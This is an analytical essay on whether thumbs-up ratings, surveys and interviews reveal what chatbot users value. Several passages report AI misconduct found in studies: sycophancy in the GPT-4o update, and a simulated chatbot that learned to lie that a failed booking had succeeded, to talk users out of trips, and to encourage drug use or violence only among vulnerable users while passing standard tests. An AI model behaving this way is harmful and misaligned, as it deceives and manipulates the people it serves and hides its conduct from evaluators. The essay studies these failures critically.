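ChatGPT users could see the flattery that weekend, but outsiders can't check what caused it. Neither of OpenAI's statements compares a model trained with the new ratings signal to an otherwise identical model trained without it. The company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem.

Journalists have confirmed part of the story. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, cites four OpenAI employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the same investigation reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that the version was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. OpenAI, however, says that nobody explicitly flagged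 sycophancy in hands-on testing. On both accounts, some staff had doubts, but the company gave more weight to users' reactions.

The Decoder notes that the older version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too. If so, the reward added in April can't be the only cause.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences should make a model more sycophantic. In the idealised form of this training, the chance of each possible answer changes as follows:

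new chance ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how hard the developers push the model towards answers with high rewards. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting, the model will agree 54% of the time when β is 1 and 76% when β is 2. If correcting earns one point more, agreement falls to 14% when β is 1. A model that initially never agreed with false claims would still never agree with them, whatever the rewards.

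The average reward can be misleading, because the formula gives huge weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose corrections always earn 1 point, while agreement earns 5 points 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. Corrections earn far more on average, and when β is 1, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 28%. But when β is 2, it rises to 93%. A developer who saw good results from gentle training could therefore get bad results from stronger training.

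Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the direction of this bias predicted how the model's behaviour would change. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's judgments contain such a bias, using three collections of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors to a public website vote for the answer they prefer. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

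| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not a concern, and the overall bias is too small to say that people simply reward flattery. But visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that backed mistaken claims about morals or relationships. The site is probably the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button, because visitors ask whatever they like and pick whichever answer pleases them. A language model graded the answers, and in two checks it matched human judgments on about 92% of examples.

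*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. It also found that sycophancy made people trust the models more.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warned in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings could produce something worse than flattery. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They then repeated the process, each time collecting ratings of the newest version's conversations and training it on them.

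In one scenario, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. Users tended to give the chatbot a bad rating if it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that it had made the booking or to talk them out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). In another scenario, users of a therapy chatbot wanted approval for things like drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage that behavior.

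Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy scenario with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour, but only with those users. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 20 approve only of encouragement and 980 only of sensible advice:

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up |
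|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 980 |
| Encourages everyone | 20 |
| Encourages the 20 and gives the rest sensible advice | 1,000 |

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it gets more approval by treating them differently. In the simulation, it responded to cues in the users' background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model, presumably because they didn't contain those cues.

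The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

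The simulation can't show how often any of this would happen with real people, because the researchers decided what the users would reward. In one scenario, users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers admit this is unrealistic but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to cause the problem.

Later evidence supports parts of the warning. The GPT-4o update showed that a model could flatter real users and pass a company's checks. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about facts and code. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user just before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. Models can therefore adapt their agreement to the person, but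 none of these findings shows a chatbot learning from real ratings to pick out vulnerable users.

### Conversations people may come to regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Clio so that nobody had to read the conversations. They call a person "disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

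A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers measured only the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation for three kinds of disempowerment potential, scoring each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the examples show how each kind might arise for Ana.

| Potential for | Example | Moderate | Severe |
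|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms that her manager is plotting against her | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Borrowed value judgments | Claude rules on whether it would be selfish to leave | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that aren't her own | Claude writes an angry letter, and she sends it unchanged | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. These rates are rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

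Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects.

People may like being told that they are right or being told what to do. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The average also includes conversations in which Claude failed at the task. If Claude writes a letter that Ana sends unchanged, it has at least done what she asked, so some of the extra approval may be ordinary satisfaction. The people who rate conversations may also differ from other users.

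Some conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. When people had acted against their own values or adopted Claude's judgments, ratings were well below average. These low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the signs of harm often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of these beliefs, and most showed no regret.

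High ratings cause a training problem only if a reward model learns from them. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among the results. Letting it choose from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones it picked. Its training had apparently not produced a strong preference for such answers, but it had not produced a preference against them either.

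### Votes against refusals

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found a more obvious conflict between approval and safety. They used software to find the main ways in which pairs of answers differed, without deciding in advance what to look for, and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for the answer's length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

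On LMArena, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Users can have good reason to dislike a refusal, but in the clearest examples, one model had rightly refused a harmful request, the other had often complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, where paid workers compared the answers, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points.

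Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the clearest examples and trained a small reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its scores for other abilities, such as maths and following instructions, didn't change significantly. Relabelling also changed LMArena's rankings of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

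The improvement came from overruling the voters, which is much easier to defend when they chose instructions for a crime than when they chose, say, a blunt answer about religion. The test also covered only a reward model, not a chatbot trained with it.

The study also found votes that could easily be misread as values. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, the likelier reason was that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who want to know how to cut their emissions.

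### The model shapes the log

Apart from the problems with ratings, a chatbot can influence what people ask it, and those requests may later become training data. Cheng and colleagues found that people underestimate how often they ask chatbots for verdicts and decisions. They also ran two experiments to investigate why people make these requests.

In the first study, 520 Americans discussed a personal decision with a partner in a text chat. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant. Everyone was actually talking to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. When people thought they were talking to an AI, they asked for a judgment, a decision or the words to send someone in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% when they thought they were talking to a human.

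The label may not explain the whole gap. The researchers had told the "human" version to act like a person, so it also behaved differently. To reduce this problem, they looked at each participant's second message, sent after only one reply from the partner. The gap remained (16.9% against 7.9%), but even that one reply could have influenced what people asked.

The second analysis used a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a chatbot. Researchers had randomly assigned them to one that affirmed them, one that challenged them or one that did neither:

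| Chatbot | Messages asking for a judgment, decision or text |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.4% |
| Challenging | 5.5% |
| Balanced | 4.4% |

Random assignment makes this better evidence that a chatbot's behaviour changes what people ask for. But flattery can't be the whole explanation, since a chatbot that contradicted people had the same effect. Perhaps people who have just heard a strong opinion are more likely to ask for another, or the balanced chatbot differed in some other way. The effect is small, at about one extra request per 100 messages, and the count comes from a language model with imperfect accuracy.

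A developer who saw only the sycophantic chatbot's log, which contained about 23% more of these requests than the balanced chatbot's, might still wrongly conclude that its users were keener to be told what to do. If the developer then made the next model more decisive, its log might contain even more such requests. Cheng and colleagues found no sign of this feedback loop within the three weeks, as the trends over time didn't differ between the three groups. But nobody retrained the chatbots on the conversations, so the experiment couldn't test the full loop.

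### Can ratings work beside other signals?

OpenAI still defends using ratings, because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". This is reasonable, since the developer learns something useful when Ana marks down an answer full of jargon, just as it would from a typed complaint. The harm might be small if other evidence could correct the ratings' mistakes.

OpenAI had such evidence in April 2025 but gave it too little weight. By the company's own account, the main reward had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened that reward's influence, and the company gave the A/B test more weight than testers' doubts. More signals would have made little difference unless one of them could stop the release. OpenAI has promised to block releases over behaviour even when ratings are good, which addresses this problem directly.

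In the booking simulation, the second signal came from GPT-4o-mini, which could remove any conversation from training. But it screened for obviously harmful behaviour, and a remark about the weather in New York seems harmless. Checking whether the chatbot had told the customer about the error would have caught both the lies and the discouragement.

The LMArena study gives the strongest support for keeping ratings. Changing 1,000 votes made the reward model much safer, and the remaining votes were as useful as before. But Movva and colleagues couldn't tell from the votes alone which ones to change, so they had to rely on their own view of which requests a chatbot should refuse.

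The Claude conversations are the hardest case. Asking people again after a few weeks, in line with OpenAI's promise to value long-term satisfaction, might show that they regret a letter Claude wrote for them. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers should optimise chatbots for people's well-being instead of their immediate approval. But a later rating wouldn't help someone who still believes a false story that Claude agreed with. If Claude has convinced Ana that her manager is plotting against her, she may be even more grateful a month later.

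## Does asking people directly give better evidence of their values?

A thumbs-up shows that Ana liked a response, but not what she cares about. A developer could ask her directly. Researchers have asked people about their values using sliders, short essays, interviews and votes, and in one large project they can compare what people said with the responses they later favored.

### Sliders and ratings

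In the PRISM project, Kirk and colleagues linked 1,500 people's survey answers to their ratings of chatbots. In the survey, conducted in late 2023, participants used sliders to show how much each quality in a chatbot mattered to them. Factuality averaged 89 out of 100, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and people disagreed widely about the latter.

Most participants then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The researchers stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100.

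Since the sliders had matched people's later reasons for their choices only weakly, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, investigated whether they matched the ratings any better. In simplified form, their model is

rating = average for the conversation + (β + γ × importance) × quality + error

Here β is how much people in general reward a quality, such as factuality, and γ is how much more they reward it if they had called it important. If people reward what they say they want, γ should be positive. Chen and colleagues measured the qualities in three ways:

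| How they measured a quality | Average γ (rating points) |
|---|---|
| A simple feature of the text | 0.08 |
| A mix of features chosen to predict people's impressions | 0.42 |
| Other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer | 0.93 |

The first result is too close to zero to count as a match, but it is weak evidence that people don't want what they say they want, because factuality was measured by counting the numbers and capitalised words in an answer. That count had almost nothing to do with how factual people found the answer. With the third measure, people who stressed creativity gave higher ratings to models that others found creative. Those models might have been better overall, since models that people admired for one quality tended to do well on all of them. But when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average γ fell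 to −0.06.

People's stated priorities match their ratings, but only weakly. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher, though the survey had no question about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, but their general priorities did not predict how much credit they gave.

People's slider responses and written feedback did little to help predict their individual choices. A model trained on everyone's ratings predicted with 65.8% accuracy which answer a person would rate higher. Adding the person's slider responses brought no detectable improvement, and adding their written feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Six conversations per person may be too few to learn from.

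### One word, several wishes

PRISM's participants also wrote a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read all 1,500 answers and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while fewer than a quarter asked for any other single quality.

But people meant different things by truth. Some wanted plain facts, and some wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves. Others wanted the consensus of experts, and a few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, or objected to censorship. These wishes can conflict. An answer about a disputed medical treatment that leaves out fringe views may satisfy someone who wants the expert consensus but bother someone who objects to censorship.

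People disagreed on other subjects. Of the 15% who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57% wanted it to be more like a person and 33% objected. Many also attached conditions that a slider or a choice between two answers can't record, such as that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in a random sample of 50 conversations. Only 12 answers contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Those users may have wanted the truth but failed to recognise it, which is a reason to trust what people say about truthfulness over which answers they choose.

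Written answers also leave things out. They averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as whatever came to mind first. The question was about how an AI should behave, so the fact that nobody asked for forgiveness or inner harmony doesn't show whether people value them. The labels are also uncertain, since two people who labelled the same answers agreed only moderately.

### Asking the same people again

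People's stated wishes seem to be more than passing thoughts, since most people still endorse them years later. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025. When people saw the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted, even though the share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

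People can agree with their own old words more easily than they can come up with the same ones again, so the 92% probably overstates how stable their wishes were. Just under half of participants edited their instructions when they had the chance, mostly in small ways.

The returning participants also talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They ranked the models and rated them on sliders in the same session, and the two methods produced the same favourite 68.8% of the time. But the model that someone spoke to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite in only 30–39% of cases, when random picks would match 25% of the time. People may well write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them.

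One of the four models was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. Participants chose the adjusted model's first answer as their favourite 31.8% of the time and the other model's 28.5%, so adjusting for the individual added little. Both models became more flattering than the original, and people rewarded them for it. Asking for a rating straight after a conversation therefore has the same weakness as a thumbs-up.

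### Interviews with 80,508 people

An interviewer can ask people for their reasons. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude set up to conduct interviews. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so within a week.

The interviewer asked everyone a fixed set of questions and made up follow-ups as it went. One was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Others asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and how its development might go against what the person valued. Claude then read the transcripts and put each person's main hope into one category:

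| Main hope | Share |
|---|---|
| Doing better or more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Managing daily life | 13.5% |
| More time for family, friends and leisure | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% |
| Starting or growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

Many people first talked about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some who had wanted AI to automate their emails said they wanted more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

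The strongest argument for asking people directly is that their chat histories can leave out things they value. The Colombian worker's history might contain hundreds of work tasks and never mention their mother. A developer with only that history would build a better tool for those tasks. That might be exactly right, but if the worker's boss responded by sending more work, the developer wouldn't know the tool had failed. Some interviewees said their bosses had done this.

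The percentages are less reliable than the stories. Each person could have only one main hope, so someone who wanted to earn more and see more of their children was counted for only one of the two. Only 11.1% were counted under time for family and leisure, but Claude found at least one mention of saving time as a benefit in half the interviews.

Asking about a deeper hope may also have pushed people towards an admirable answer. Someone who just hates email still has to name one, and wanting to see more of their family sounds better than wanting to watch television.

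### A company interviewing its own users

Anthropic acknowledges that the people it interviewed were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and that asking about hopes before fears may have kept them focused on the positive. A huge sample doesn't correct for this. If 600 of every 1,000 users are pleased with a chatbot, and 5% of them but only 1% of the others accept an interview, then 30 of the 34 people interviewed are pleased, or 88% instead of 60%. Inviting a million more users would leave the figure at 88%.

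Claude also conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and helped to pick the quotations, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, wrote the report. People still voiced plenty of criticism. About 19% said that AI hadn't delivered what they hoped for, 11% worried that it was too agreeable, and one American complained that Claude had encouraged their narcissism. But the transcripts don't show what people would have told an interviewer with no stake in the answer. Anthropic could find out by having a human interviewer from a university talk to a few hundred randomly chosen users. It could also have outsiders sort a sample of the transcripts without seeing Claude's labels, to check Claude's sorting.

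Anthropic called its study of 80,508 conversations the largest qualitative study ever done. Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026) explains that "qualitative" describes a study's purpose as well as the kind of data it collects. That purpose is to understand people's experience, and reducing the conversations to nine percentages turns the study back into something much like a survey.

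### What the wider public said

Anthropic (2026) also paid for a survey that included people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and Anthropic weighted the answers to match the population. The results look very different from the interviews:

| | Claude users | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Question about hopes | What would AI do for you? (open) | Pick three hopes for AI from a list of 17 |
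| Most common hope | Better work (18.8%) | Curing diseases (48%) |
| Worried about jobs | 22% raised it | 64% marked it on a list of 20 harms |

The public may have chosen curing disease more often than Claude's users mentioned it because the two groups were asked differently, so the gap doesn't show that the public cares more about it. "What would AI do for you?" invites a personal answer, and few people would think of curing Alzheimer's unless it had touched their family. A list that includes curing diseases reminds everyone of it, and people could choose three hopes instead of one. The difference in worry about jobs is hard to interpret for the same reason, since ticking a box takes less effort than raising a subject unprompted. Anthropic warns that even the hopes and fears within its survey aren't comparable, because it asked about them in different ways.

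Comparisons between people who answered the same question are safer. Of the Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. A company that listened only to its users would underestimate the public's worry. But Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that, among the Claude users interviewed, those whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about losing their jobs. Both findings can be true, because people who take up AI early may be optimistic by temperament, while those among them who see it do most of their work have more reason to fear for their jobs.

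The public also ranked therapy and relief from loneliness lowest among its hopes. Some of the same people may confide in a chatbot. They may not think of that as therapy, or they may do it without wanting society to rely on it.

### Voting on which value is wiser

Surveys and interviews leave a developer with thousands of conflicting answers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose combining them with a method called moral graph elicitation. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. If you're picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, checking that it's open is only a practical requirement, but looking for a place where the two of you can talk intimately reflects a value.

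They tried the method on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. It works in four steps:

1. The participant picks a dilemma that someone has put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion. In another, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework.
2. GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant answers with a slogan, it asks about a choice they have made themselves, or about somebody they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.
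3. GPT-4 writes the answer up as a "values card", a title with a short list of things to attend to. The participant edits it until it seems right.
4. The participant reads three stories, also by GPT-4, in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's, and says whether the person became wiser.

If most voters say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second. The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, the method Google devised for ranking web pages. In a simple case, where each value has at most one arrow leading away from it,

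score = 1 + 0.85 × (total score of the values with arrows pointing to it)

Voters might think "help him see why the work matters" is wiser than each of three other ways to handle the homework, and "find out what he is struggling with" is wiser still. The first then has three arrows pointing to it and a score of 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55. The second has only one arrow, but it comes from the first, so the score is 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. The second therefore ranks higher, although it would rank lower if arrows were simply counted.

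Klingefjord and colleagues wanted this effect because it might help a wise but unusual view rise in the ranking. For the abortion dilemma, they tracked a value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself. It ranked at the top under PageRank but slightly lower when they counted direct votes.

The process took a median of 15 minutes. It produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the votes contradicted each other. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the result was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked first.

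The agreement is impressive for a subject like abortion, but GPT-4 may have produced some of it. The researchers told it to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a skilled writer can do that for many pairs of values in either direction. They acknowledge that the model could introduce bias. A stricter test would show half the voters an equally persuasive story for the opposite move, and keep only the arrows that voters still supported.

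The method also moves participants from the issue they raised to a different one. A participant who begins with "abortion is murder" ends up with a card about how to advise a frightened girl, perhaps by helping her find someone older and wiser to talk to. Klingefjord and colleagues think a more personal value lies behind such slogans, and people who started with one felt as well represented as everyone else. But some of them surely believe that abortion is murder, and a graph that leaves this out shows agreement on how a chatbot should talk to the girl, not on abortion.

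Participants judged values written for other dilemmas just as suitable for their own dilemma as values written for it (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply widely. It could also mean that the cards describing the values are too general to distinguish a dilemma about a girl's pregnancy from one about a boy's homework, although participants saw only cards that software had picked as relevant to their concerns.

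### What should a developer obey?

AI developers already rely on different kinds of evidence. Here is what each might take from Ana on the night she asks for a resignation letter:

| Source of authority | Evidence from Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A thumbs-up for the letter | She may like an answer that harms her |
| Written principles | None | Several may apply, with no rule for choosing |
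| Instructions | "Write my resignation letter" | She may regret it by Thursday |
| Considered values | What she attends to when she decides about work | Finding out takes time, and the questions can steer her |

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI explained the latest version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published in October. Under this version, models should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of those values. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also pointed to a commitment to design answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or time spent on the site.

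The PRISM results give this policy some support, since specific requests about length predicted people's ratings better than their general priorities did. The policy also keeps a chatbot from refusing to write Ana's letter on the assumption that it knows her better than she does. But an instruction only tells the model what to do now. Ana may have given it because it serves one of her values, even though it conflicts with one, or because she was tired. "Ordinarily" leaves room for the model to ask whether she wants to sleep on it before she sends the letter. OpenAI says that more capable models need judgment where instructions run out, so the policy depends a good deal on how well models recognize those cases.

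### Do answers reveal values or create them?

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they choose things. Chen and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's classic argument that people explain their judgments with plausible theories about what should have mattered. They also cite experiments by Johansson and colleagues in which people explained choices they hadn't made. The PRISM data fit this view. When people said they had chosen an answer for its factuality, they had usually also rated it as factual. But they tended to see longer answers as more factual, so length may have swayed people who sincerely believed they were rewarding accuracy.

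A value that someone first puts into words during an interview is harder to interpret. Participants in the moral graph study said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They may have discovered a value they already held, settled a question they had never considered, or gone along with a fluent chatbot.

An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could recruit 200 people who want AI to handle their email, then ask half of them what they would do with the free time and the other half what it would do for their career. If 60 of the first 100 talk about family and only 15 of the second 100 do, the answer depends on the question for at least 45% of people. Asking everyone again a month later, without prompting, would show whose answers had lasted.

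A value that someone forms by thinking hard is still a real value. People often find out what they care about by having to decide, and an endorsed preference is by definition one that survives reflection. The danger is that whoever leads the reflection can influence the result. If a chatbot company uses its own model to interview people and write up their answers, the model's tendencies could shape the values of millions of people, and the company would then find that users agreed with it partly because of that influence.

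### Showing people their own logs

Logs and questions have different faults, so a good study would use each to check the other. Cheng and colleagues came close when they showed people charts of their own chatbot use. A larger study could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit 1,000 people, including light users, who donate their chat histories. Donors can remove any conversation, and the researchers record how many they take out.
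2. Before seeing anything, everyone fills in a values questionnaire and guesses what they use the chatbot for.
3. A random half see a plain summary of their habits and 12 of their own conversations, picked by chance and not for being striking. They say what they had wanted, what happened next, and whether they would like more or less of each pattern. The other half answer the same questions from memory.
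4. The summary includes one pattern from somebody else's history, which the researchers reveal at the end. People who accept it as their own are probably too willing to agree.
5. A month later, everyone answers again without seeing their logs. A pattern counts as endorsed only if the person approves of it both times.

Ana might learn from her log that she had asked for help with messages to her manager 31 times since January. She could say that she was glad of the help, that she wished she had spoken to him in person, or that half the messages were for a colleague whose English is poor. No one could tell from the log alone which of these was true, but without it she might have guessed that there were only five messages.

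The earlier studies give an idea of the price. PRISM paid £9 an hour for 70 minutes, and PRISM-X paid £12 an hour for 52 minutes, so each spent a little over £10 per person. The figures below assume £12 an hour and plausible rates for the rest:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 90 minutes each for 1,000 people | £18,000 |
| £5 each for their logs | £5,000 |
| Recruitment site's fee, at a third of payments | £7,700 |
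| Automatic labelling of 1.4 billion tokens at £2 per million | £2,800 |
| 100 hours of checking labels by hand, at £20 an hour | £2,000 |
| Two researchers for a year | £120,000 |
| **Total** | **£155,500** |

For that price, the researchers could measure how much seeing their own logs changes the share of participants who answer yes to a yes-or-no question, to within about 6 percentage points. Replacing the participants with simulations would save little money and lose a lot of accuracy. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant and read that person's real conversations, it named the person's favourite model only 40% of the time.

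An AI company could run the study for much less because it already has the logs. Anthropic says it may combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, for interviews completed after 23 March 2026. The summaries are grouped to protect privacy, so the combined data could show that people who hope for more family time often use Claude for email, but researchers couldn't use it to go through Ana's messages with her. Outsiders would also want to check the results. In a pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers publish findings that were inconvenient for the company, but gave them only grouped results, not the conversations.

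People seem fairly willing to be asked. On average, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from their ratings and stated wishes at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer what they want without asking at 53. They were less comfortable with the use of their chat history than with direct questions, so a study that asks for the full history first will lose some participants. Ana, for example, might agree to talk about her 31 messages but refuse to share them.
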